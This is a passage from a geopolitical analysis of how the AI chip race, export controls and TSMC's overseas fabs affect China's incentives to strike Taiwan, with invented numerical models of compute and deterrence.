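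Thompson returned to the subject in early 2026, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, after Anthropic's chief executive compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson pointed out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. He thinks destroying TSMC would become China's best strategy if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage.

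Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and could even turn the West's advantage in chips into a decisive Chinese advantage in AI. Sherry Hsiao, by contrast, thinks AI has changed much less for Beijing than for Washington.

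For the race to add much to Beijing's reasons for attacking, its leaders would have to believe four things:

1. AI will decide the balance of power, so it matters a great deal who is ahead.
2. China is losing and won't catch up if it carries on as it is.
3. A cut-off would slow the United States much more than China, and soon enough to change the outcome.
4. China has no cheaper way to slow its rival.

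Outsiders know little about whether Chinese leaders hold the first belief. They can more easily check, at least roughly, whether the third is true, because that depends on how many chips each side has and how much AI progress requires getting more.

### How a cut-off would change the balance of compute

In an invented example, the United States starts with 100 units of compute, the processing power available to train and run AI systems, and China starts with 10. Each plans to double its total every year. After the cut-off, the United States adds only a tenth of the chips it had planned to, while China still adds all of its own.

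| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no cut-off | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| United States, cut-off | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| China | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| American advantage, no cut-off | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| American advantage, cut-off | 10 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 | 3.25 to 1 |

With a tenth of its planned additions, the United States would add exactly as much as China and stay 90 units ahead, however long the cut-off lasted. China's total would rise quickly as a share of America's but never overtake it. After five years the United States would have 410 units and China 320. Even if no new chips reached the United States, China would need a little over three years to catch up. The reversal that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would therefore require a nearly complete cut-off lasting years, or much faster growth in China.

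Figures for a year's chip production are easier to find than figures for the chips each country already has. Domino Theory reports that China produced about 160,000 AI chips in 2025, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's most advanced processors, compared with about 4 million American chips, 25 times as many, mostly made in Taiwan. If a cut-off removed 90 percent of the American supply, the remaining 400,000 chips would still be two and a half times China's output. It would have to remove 96 percent to bring the American supply down to China's output.

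These production figures understate China's position because they leave out the American processors that Chinese companies buy or smuggle. The gap in spending is smaller. Domino Theory puts expected investment in AI infrastructure at about $600 billion for the five largest American companies and $70 billion for their main Chinese competitors, a ratio of a little under nine to one. That is close to the example's ten to one, though a dollar doesn't buy the same amount of compute in both countries.

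#### What would still reach American companies

Even a tenth may be too high an estimate for the first few months. Most chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, so the United States could have plenty of wafers but very few usable processors until someone set up enough packaging elsewhere. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in 2025 that the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

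Other manufacturers could not quickly make up the difference. Samsung and Intel have advanced fabs, but Thompson notes that moving a chip design to another company's process takes years. The industry also has no spare capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that customers saw its silicon, more than electricity, as the bottleneck in building data centres. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, but a new fab takes two to three years to build, so Wei expected the investment to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. If missiles destroyed the Taiwanese fabs, the shortage would probably last longer than the two years in the example.

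#### The compute America already owns

A cut-off would not remove the chips already in American data centres. Training a leading model also takes fewer chips than many people assume. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

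Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, about 32,000 H100s could train a model requiring 10²⁶ calculations in three months. That is less than 1 percent of the 4 million chips the United States got in 2025, most of which were newer and faster. American companies could go on training models of this size for years with the chips they have. China could too, since its 160,000 chips from 2025 would be enough for at least five such runs at once.

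Developers use only a small share of their chips for the final training run, however. They also run many experiments beforehand and need a great many chips to serve customers afterwards. In an emergency, companies could move chips from customers to research. If research used 20 of America's 100 units, taking another 20 from customers would double research's supply, matching a normal year's growth in the example. The companies would lose revenue, and they could do this only once or twice before they ran out of chips to move. Chips also wear out. If 5 percent failed each year, the United States would have about 120 units after two years instead of 130.

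### How long the cut-off would delay American AI

AI also improves because researchers find better algorithms, which get more capability from the same chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He was discussing how AI companies might limit their own pace, but if most progress comes from better algorithms, a shortage of new chips from Taiwan should slow AI less.

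Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. In the example, a normal year would double America's chips and make each one six times as productive, for a twelvefold gain in one year and a 144-fold gain in two. With the cut-off, the United States would have 1.3 times as many chips after two years, each 36 times as productive, for a gain of about 47-fold. It would normally reach that point in under 19 months, so the cut-off would have delayed it by about five months.

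That assumes researchers find better algorithms just as fast with fewer chips, which is probably wrong. They need compute to test their ideas, and Kaplan also calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli applies a simple model to a single company. The pace of algorithmic progress in the model is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45, so researchers with half as much compute would progress at about 73 percent of the pace. If the whole American industry behaved the same way, two years of the cut-off would delay it by about nine months.

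In a third model, chips matter even more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, and derive that growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute. America's compute would normally double twice in two years, but with the cut-off it would grow by only 30 percent, or 0.38 of a doubling. The United States would therefore make less than five months' normal progress in those two years, a delay of about 19 months.

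A cut-off would hurt China too. The next table assumes that it would halve China's additions, because Chinese companies would lose the American processors they had been getting and foreign firms would stop servicing machines in China's fabs. China would then have 25 units after two years instead of 40. All the delays are calculated from the invented example, so they show how much the assumptions matter and are not forecasts.

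| How progress depends on compute | American delay after two years | Chinese delay | China's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve at the usual pace | 5 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| Fewer experiments slow algorithms down | 9 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| All progress is proportional to compute growth | 19 months | 8 months | 11 months |

The middle row seems the most reasonable. Whitfill and colleagues based their model on 2019 to 2025, when compute and capabilities both grew at steady rates, so it is hard to tell from those years what would happen if only one slowed. Their model also rules out rapid AI self-improvement through software alone. McCandlish's figures are evidence against the bottom row, since Anthropic advanced the state of the art in 2026 with modest training runs.

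But Anthropic used a large number of chips overall to make that progress. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. METR had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI, but Tadepalli thinks the share is below half after accounting for the company's additional research compute. This makes the top row look too optimistic for the United States.

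Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so the doubling in the example may be too slow. If planned American compute grew fourfold a year, the delay in the top row would be seven months instead of five. But spending by two successful companies probably grows faster than the national total, because they buy chips that others would have bought.

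McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work of finding algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. But the AI systems doing this work would need chips, so the speed-up wouldn't necessarily protect American progress from a cut-off. In Tadepalli's model, a chip shortage doesn't affect human labour. If AI did all the research, labour would depend on compute just as experiments do, and halving the compute would halve the pace of progress instead of reducing it by 27 percent. Automation could therefore make American AI progress both much faster and more vulnerable to a cut-off.

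### What a short Chinese lag implies

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick put Chinese developers only a few months behind American ones in August 2025, and Hsiao still measured the American lead in months in September 2026. China has stayed this close with perhaps a tenth of the compute, which suggests that chips matter less than the argument requires.

Part of the explanation is that matching a capability is easier than reaching it first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year. That is much faster than Epoch AI's estimate, partly because the paper tracks the most efficient models rather than the most capable ones. At those rates, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute could match the rival's models after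 seven to ten months. If a cut-off reduced the American compute advantage to 3.25 to 1, the lag would shrink to three and a half to five months.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, trained its V3 model on the H800, a processor that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which about 2,000 H800s could complete in two months. Epoch AI also found that some improvements in algorithms, including the transformer design behind most modern AI, help much more at large scale. American developers would still have far more compute than DeepSeek after a cut-off, so they could keep finding and using such improvements.

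Chinese companies also learn from American models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its restrictions to collect its models' outputs, which a developer can use to train another model. Domino Theory reports that Anthropic made a similar complaint about DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot less than two weeks later. If a cut-off slowed the American companies, their Chinese followers would have less to copy and might slow too. China's relative gain would then be smaller than it appears in the table.

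A short lag weakens the second of the four beliefs, because a country that is a few months behind and keeping up has little reason to think it is losing irrevocably. But it also makes the third more plausible, because a relative gain of five months might be enough to put China in front. Leaders of either country would risk a war over five months only if they thought a small lead could become permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this might happen if AI systems started improving their successors with little human help, and the first country to reach that point pulled further ahead.

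The argument is stronger if the number of chips matters more than the quality of the best model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend partly on how many AI agents a country can run. Suppose both countries had equally good models, but the United States could run ten times as many copies to design weapons, write software or find weaknesses in enemy networks. China could not close that gap by copying algorithms. A cut-off that reduced the American advantage to 3.25 to 1 would help China a great deal, even if China never trained a better model. The advantage would also build up over many years, which would give Beijing more time to act and the United States more time to build fabs elsewhere.

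#### If Washington struck back at Chinese chipmaking

Both examples assume that Chinese factories keep producing. If China destroyed TSMC to win the AI race, American leaders would have an obvious reason to attack Chinese AI chip production in return, with cyberattacks or missiles. If those attacks stopped production completely, China would stay at 10 units while the United States reached 110 and then 130. The war would have widened the American advantage from tenfold to thirteenfold.

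Bombing factories in Chinese cities would be a dangerous escalation, and an American president might refuse to do it. But American missiles hit the mainland in some of the CSIS blockade war games, so Beijing could hardly count on its own factories being safe.

### Cheaper ways to slow a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues are better known for another idea in the same paper, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that seems close to dominating AI. Spies could tamper with a model or its training data, and hackers could make chips fail more often or attack a data centre's cooling and power. Missile strikes on data centres are among the most severe options in the paper, but Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary.

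If this is right, China could try several things before attacking Taiwan. Sabotage is cheaper, and the victim may never be sure who did it or even that it happened. China could also aim sabotage at the project it was most worried about, whereas destroying TSMC would cut off every phone maker and hospital that buys its chips.

The effects of sabotage may not last, however. Stuxnet, the computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An American developer that lost a training run could resume from a saved copy. Several large companies are also working on AI, so sabotaging one would not stop the others. Destroying Taiwan's fabs would slow all of them for years.

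China might combine the two approaches by sabotaging the fabs. Domino Theory suggests that AI-assisted hacking could degrade TSMC's production and slow the American buildout without the political costs of a military attack. In August 2018, a virus accidentally brought in with a new machine spread through several of TSMC's fabs and stopped production, but the company recovered within about three days. A deliberate attack could do more damage, especially if it quietly lowered the yield for months, but it would also spoil chips for TSMC's Chinese customers.

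Beijing could also threaten the fabs without attacking them. According to Domino Theory, the day after Trump met Xi in South Korea in 2025, the Chinese embassy posted that a Chinese satellite system was watching Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters and eight fabs. The post was formally a warning to Taiwanese separatists, but Domino Theory reads it as a hint at what might happen if American export controls continued, which is plausible but hard to prove. If such hints won China better access to chips, it would close some of the gap without a war.

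### The risk of nuclear war

China could fire missiles at TSMC without landing troops, but that would still be an attack on Taiwan and on an industry that American leaders consider vital. The more important AI is, the more likely Washington would be to respond with force. If Beijing believes AI is worth a war, it therefore can't assume that the United States would treat the loss of its chips as a commercial matter.

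Suppose that losing the AI race would do Beijing 1,000 units of harm and a nuclear war 20,000. A missile strike with a 2 percent risk of nuclear war would carry an expected harm of 400 from that risk alone, so it would have to reduce China's chance of losing the race by at least 40 percentage points to be worthwhile. Sabotage that reduced the chance by only 5 points, with a 0.1 percent risk of nuclear war, would prevent 50 units of expected harm and add 20. With these numbers, Beijing would choose sabotage unless the strike was extremely effective.

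The result changes completely if Beijing thinks losing the race would be as bad as a nuclear war. A strike would then be worth the nuclear risk if it reduced the chance of losing by just over 2 percentage points. So the way people talk about AI could be dangerous. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote a former adviser to Joe Biden who would not want to live in a world where only China had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. If Chinese leaders heard enough of this and came to feel the same about a world where only America had AGI, they might think even a small chance of preventing it was worth a war.

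Governments have faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could do little to retaliate.

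These cases suggest that governments are more willing to attack a rival's dangerous technology when the rival is weak. In 1964 China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States still held back. If China struck TSMC, its rival would be the United States, which has thousands of nuclear weapons. The precedent is less reassuring for AI, though, because American leaders could live with a small Chinese arsenal, while a country with vastly better AI might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways it might do so, such as finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, but nobody knows whether AI will be able to do any of them.

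### Forecasts that link AI to a war over Taiwan

A cut-off would matter only if it came long enough before an American breakthrough. In the middle row of the delay table, six months of the cut-off would set the United States back by less than two months, and stocks of finished chips would shorten that delay further. If Beijing thought a breakthrough was six months away, destroying the fabs would come too late. If it expected the breakthrough in ten years, new plants outside Taiwan would probably have made a cut-off much less effective by then. The temptation would be greatest if Chinese leaders expected a breakthrough in perhaps one to five years.

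AI executives have predicted AGI within a few years, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that several political dates fall in the same period. Xi has told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party will hold its next congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both have presidential elections in 2028. The overlap is mostly coincidental, and Xi's order does not mean he has decided to attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give reasons for him to wait, including a weak economy, corruption in the armed forces and the possibility that Beijing regards AGI as hype.

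The best-known scenario connecting the AI race to Taiwan is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI starts to automate AI research and an American company pulls ahead. Chinese officials consider invading or blockading Taiwan because the United States has so much more compute. The scenario follows the same reasoning as Thompson and shows how a crisis might unfold, but it is a story written to be plausible, so it is not evidence that the reasoning is correct.

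Most numerical forecasts give only the chance of a war, not its cause. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that many analysts saw at least a 10 percent chance of an invasion within a decade. Around the start of 2026, users of the prediction site Manifold put the chance at roughly 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. They bet with play money, and the figures don't show how much of the risk, if any, they attributed to AI. To measure that, a forecaster would have to estimate the chance of war twice, once assuming that Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to reach AGI and once assuming that they didn't.

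A war could also disrupt the AI race even if AI didn't cause it. If the chance of a war for purely political reasons were 4 percent a year, the chance of one within five years would be 18 percent. American AI developers would lose their chips just as they would if Beijing had attacked to stop them, so forecasts of when AGI will arrive should allow for a war over Taiwan even if China's leaders have no interest in the race.

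## How export controls and new plants abroad change the incentives over time

How much each side would lose in a war over Taiwan depends on how badly it needs the island's chips, and that need is changing quickly. Since 2022 the United States has kept most of the best AI chips out of China. China is building up its own chip industry, and TSMC is putting plants in the United States, Japan and Germany. By the early 2030s both China and the United States may need Taiwan less, but their dependence is unlikely to fall at the same time.

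### What China can still buy

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 and of other chips above certain limits on speed. Nvidia designed weaker versions that stayed under the limits, and Washington tightened the limits a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, then agreed that summer to let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 percent. The Commerce Department wrote this into its rules in January 2026, deciding each licence application separately. Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors remained barred.

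Those rules covered American designs, so a Chinese company could still design its own AI chip and pay TSMC to make it. In 2024, researchers found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei AI chip. Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC since 2020 and had apparently used another Chinese company as a front. Washington then told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In June 2025, Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of companies that Taiwanese firms need a permit to supply.

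Chinese phone makers can still have advanced chips made by TSMC. A US rule from January 2025 lets foundries make advanced chips for Chinese customers if each chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and an approved company packages it and confirms the count. TSMC makes Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 3 nm phone processor with about 19 billion transistors, which was released in May 2025.

The controls have therefore only modestly reduced China's expected loss from a war, L. Suppose China would originally have lost 50 units if Taiwan's chips stopped, 10 of them from AI processors, and the controls have already removed 8 of those 10. China would still lose 42 units, mostly through phones, computers and network equipment. It still received more than half of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023. The controls matter much more in the AI race, because China has little left to lose there and American companies have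 a great deal.

### What Chinese chipmakers can supply

SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns, which takes longer and raises the chance of an error that ruins the chip.

If China doubled its 2025 output of about 160,000 AI chips every year, it would reach 4 million in 2030. That is as many as American companies got in 2025, though they will be getting more by 2030. But China's own losses in a war would depend on Chinese demand, and 4 million good AI chips a year might cover most of it.

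Doubling that often would be hard. In December 2024 Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, and China's CXMT is still trying to catch up with the Korean manufacturers. Without that memory, more wafers from SMIC would not produce more AI processors. China is doing better with older chips, which matter more to most of its factories, and is on course to have over half the world's foundry capacity for them by 2030.

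Chinese regulators are considering a rule against using foreign foundries for advanced chips, which would end some of the country's dependence early. In her Council on Foreign Relations article, Sherry Hsiao takes this as a sign that China already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan's help. The rule would change little for Huawei, which can't use TSMC anyway. Other companies would have to accept worse chips for some years, while SMIC would gain experience from guaranteed orders.

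A government preparing for war would want a rule like this, but so would one that feared more American sanctions or wanted to help SMIC, so the proposal is poor evidence that China intends to attack. The rule would have the same effect on L whatever the motive, because a war can't cut off chips that Chinese companies have already stopped buying.

### The plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020. The fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024 and now contributes to the company's profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) shows that the rest of the site is at very different stages. TSMC's A16 and A14 processes follow 2 nm.

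| Arizona plant | Process | State in early December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025, equipment due from the last quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction, equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm and A16 | Early construction | No date |
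| Fifth fab | Not announced, though TSMC plans A14 for the site | Ground broken on 4 December | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date |

Apple says the first fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. These chips are small, so the order needs relatively few wafers. If they were all the size of a phone processor, about 100 square millimetres, a wafer would hold roughly 600 and the order would take about 14,000 wafers a month. TSMC's target for its 3 nm process alone is 165,000 wafers a month. An AI processor can be eight times as big, so the same wafers would yield far fewer of them.

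Packaging is the more serious limit, because a war would cut Arizona's AI chips off from the plants in Taiwan that package them. GeekRadar reports that TSMC began early work on its first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026, but TSMC hasn't said which chips the plant will package or when. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby that it expects to open in 2028.

TSMC's plants in Japan and Germany are mostly for older chips. Its first plant in Kumamoto, a joint venture with Sony and other Japanese companies, has produced chips of 12 nm and older since 2024, largely for cars and image sensors. A similar plant in Dresden, which TSMC owns with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, is due to start production in 2027. If a war cut off chips from Taiwan, these two plants would reduce the shortage for carmakers but would not replace Nvidia's supply. In February 2026 TSMC said that it would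 make 3 nm chips at a second plant in Kumamoto, which could eventually add to the supply of AI chips. But Kumamoto is within range of Chinese missiles and could easily be drawn into a war over Taiwan.

#### Taipei's rule on the newest processes

Taipei has promised to keep the newest chipmaking technology in Taiwan and has some legal power to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* reported that an amended industrial law would let the government restrict the export of chipmaking processes. Premier Cho Jung-tai described an "N-1" policy, under which plants abroad stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. RobotDyn's *Taiwan Ensures Chip Mastery by Holding TSMC’s Top Tech Within Borders* reported that officials have since spoken of "N-2", or two generations. DIGITIMES's *TSMC's US expansion stirs security debate as Taiwan government reaffirms N-2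 rule* reported that the government reaffirmed the stricter version when TSMC's American plans revived the debate over security.

How strict the N-2 rule is depends on what counts as a generation. By the second half of 2027, when Arizona should start making 3 nm chips, TSMC expects to be producing A16 chips in Taiwan. Arizona will be two generations behind and comply if A16 counts as a new generation after 2 nm, but it will be only one behind and break the rule if A16 counts as a version of 2 nm. Taipei reviews its list of protected technologies every year, so it has considerable discretion to find TSMC's plans acceptable.

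The lag in Arizona is longer than the rule suggests. TSMC began mass-producing 3 nm chips in Taiwan in December 2022, nearly five years before it plans to start making them in Arizona.

But the rule does little to keep AI chips in Taiwan, because AI companies don't usually use the newest process. Phone makers tend to get it first, partly because small chips suffer less from the defects of a new production line. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4 nm process that Arizona already has, and its successor, Rubin, uses 3 nm. Arizona could therefore be two generations behind and still make very good AI processors. AI chip production stays in Taiwan for now because of packaging and the large number of fabs there.

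### Lutnick's demand and the trade arrangement

In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in a television interview that he had proposed a 50-50 split to Taiwan, with the United States making half of the chips it needs. He challenged the silicon shield argument by asking how, if Taiwan made 95 percent of the chips, the United States would get the ones it needed to protect the island. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's negotiators, said days later that Taipei had not agreed to such a split and would not.

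Lutnick later spoke of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. People often confuse Lutnick's figures with Trump's prediction that the country will have half of the world's chip manufacturing by 2029, but each is a share of something different. Suppose the world buys 100 advanced chips, of which Taiwan makes 90 and American companies buy 60. Under Lutnick's 50-50 split, American plants would make half of what American companies buy, or 30 chips. Moving 40 percent of Taiwan's output would give them 36, and Trump's prediction would require 50. Cheng called the 40 percent goal unrealistic. Experts consider Trump's prediction impossible, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026).

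The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on 15 January 2026. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taipei would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. Washington promised to limit its "reciprocal" tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent. The investment included $100 billion that TSMC had already announced in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. slashes Taiwan tariffs in new semiconductor trade deal*.

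The memorandum also covers any future American tariffs on chips. A Taiwanese company building a plant in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying them, and the limit would fall to 1.5 times once the plant was finished. For a plant with a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month, the company could import 25,000 wafers' worth of chips during construction and 15,000 afterwards, when the plant would add 10,000 of its own. The total duty-free supply would stay at 25,000, but 40 percent would now be made in the United States, which matches Lutnick's figure, perhaps by coincidence. A company that used its full allowance would still import 60 percent of its American supply, so even a successful arrangement would leave a good deal of dependence on Taiwan.

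So far these limits have had few tariffs to apply to. By late May the United States had not imposed the planned chip tariffs on Taiwan, and a broader trade agreement signed in February had not yet come into force, according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* (2026). The Supreme Court had also ruled that the emergency law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them. In July Washington used another law to put a 10 percent tariff on some Taiwanese products, but Cheng said that rate was not final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). Lutnick expected Taiwan to promise another $20 billion to $30 billion by September, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

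Neither the Commerce Department's summary of the memorandum nor the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* contains a promise to defend Taiwan. The February agreement could help the island slightly in a blockade. Taiwan plans to buy $44.4 billion of American gas and oil between 2025 and 2029, and Beijing would find it harder to frighten off American suppliers than Qatari ones, although the tankers would still have to get through the blockade.

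#### TSMC's $265 billion and Taiwan's own expansion

On 16 July 2026 TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the Commerce Department's NIST. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave no firm timetable and said the pace would depend on the market and customers. When TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab in December, Wei mentioned the $100 billion again, and Trump mistook it for new money and announced a total of $365 billion. TSMC corrected him within hours, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

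TSMC is building at least as much in Taiwan as in the United States. It has 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and plans 13 more over the next several years, Focus Taiwan reported. If it builds everything it has announced in both places, 12 of the 44 plants, or about 27 percent, will be in the United States. The plants will differ in size, so the American share of output could be higher or lower. These numbers fit Cheng's description of the American plants as an "extension and expansion" of Taiwan's industry rather than a relocation, reported in Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026).

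American dependence on Taiwan's chips could grow while the new plants are being built. Raymond Greene, Washington's unofficial envoy in Taipei, points out that Taiwan's chip output is set to nearly double between 2023 and 2026, to NT$8.4 trillion (about $260 billion). Suppose American companies now buy 100 units of chips, all from Taiwan. If their demand doubled and Arizona supplied 30 percent of it, they would need 140 units from Taiwan, 40 more than now.

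Ben Thompson of Stratechery doubts that fear of war will make TSMC's customers spread their orders, because few companies will pay to insure against something that may never happen. He thinks a chip shortage is more likely to. TSMC has been cautious about building fabs that could stand empty if the AI boom ended, and its customers are losing sales as a result. If those losses pushed them to invest in Intel or Samsung, the United States would get a supply that doesn't depend on a Taiwanese company. TSMC's Arizona plants can't provide that while their processes and many of their experienced engineers come from Taiwan.

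### Why the effects have different signs

Chip dependence affects Beijing's decision on Taiwan by changing what China would lose in a war, how likely the United States would be to fight, and what China might gain, if anything, by slowing American AI.

| Change | China's losses from war | America's motive to defend Taiwan | China's gain from cutting off American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on China | Lower, mainly for AI | Slightly stronger, because the fabs now supply an American advantage | Mostly higher, because China has less to lose |
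| China's own chip industry | Lower, and still falling | Little changed | Higher, because China could keep producing |
| TSMC's plants abroad | Little changed | Probably weaker once they can replace Taiwan's chips | Lower once packaging opens |

Export controls and Chinese chipmaking both reduce deterrence because they mean China would lose less in a war. Plants in America can strengthen or weaken deterrence. They weaken one reason for the United States to fight, but they also make a strike on Taiwan's fabs a less effective way to slow the United States down.

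To see which effect is bigger, suppose that China would lose 50 units and the United States 80 if Taiwan's chips stopped, and that American dependence raises Beijing's estimate of the chance of intervention by 10 percentage points. If Beijing would lose 200 units from intervention, the added chance is an expected loss of 20. Let w again be the value Beijing puts on each unit of American loss. The chips then deter China by 50 − 80w + 20. Now suppose export controls and Chinese factories cut China's own loss to 20, and American plants later halve both the American loss and the added chance of intervention.

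| Situation | Deterrence if w = 0 | If w = 0.25 | If w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries depend heavily on Taiwan | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| China depends less, America still depends heavily | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Both depend less | 30 | 20 | 10 |

In this invented example, China's declining dependence lowers deterrence by 30 units in every column. The American plants then lower it by another 10 if Beijing cares only about its own losses, make no difference if the weight it puts on slowing its rival (w) is 0.25, and raise it by 10 if that weight is high. Someone who thinks the AI race could start a war should therefore want fabs in Arizona, while someone who thinks fear of American intervention is the main deterrent should be nervous about them. Their disagreement is largely about how much Beijing values slowing its rival.

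#### Whether the plants tie America to Taiwan

Some people in Taiwan think the plants will make the United States more committed to the island. In an article for Ketagalan Media, a site that covers Taiwan, the lawyer Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos argues that the plants give American workers, investors and politicians a direct stake in Taiwan's peace. He thinks Taiwan's leverage comes more from knowledge than from factories. As long as the newest processes appear first in Taiwan, the Arizona plants will need Taiwanese engineers and research, so a war would hurt those plants too.

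This is plausible as long as Arizona complements Taiwan. For now the Phoenix fab relies on packaging in Taiwan, which gives its customers another reason to care about the strait. If Arizona could make finished processors on its own, it would be a substitute, and a war that stopped Taiwan's fabs would make Arizona's chips more valuable. Arizona's workers and local politicians might still want to protect Taiwan, but their jobs would no longer depend on it. Herrera Ramos accepts part of this, warning that the shield could weaken if future American governments push beyond the "controlled diffusion" of technology. He also cites a large American arms sale as evidence of commitment, but Washington was selling Taiwan weapons long before TSMC went to Arizona.

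Investors with a stake in peace would also not necessarily have a reason to support fighting. If they feared for their plants, they might press Washington to settle with Beijing.

The plants could still make intervention more likely by making it easier. The Council on Foreign Relations article on the trade deal notes that Washington doesn't want a shortage of chips for its weapons to prevent it from fighting over Taiwan. Suppose the United States has older reasons for fighting worth 80 and chip reasons worth 20, but stays out because it expects losses of 105. If American plants cut the value of the chip reasons to 10 but also cut the expected losses to 85, by keeping missile factories and data centres supplied, it would fight. Weapons need relatively few chips, so a modest amount of domestic production could reduce those losses well before it replaced what Nvidia buys. This would explain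 Lutnick's question about protecting the island, though his demand for half of the country's chips goes far beyond what the armed forces need.

### Acting before the dependence shifts

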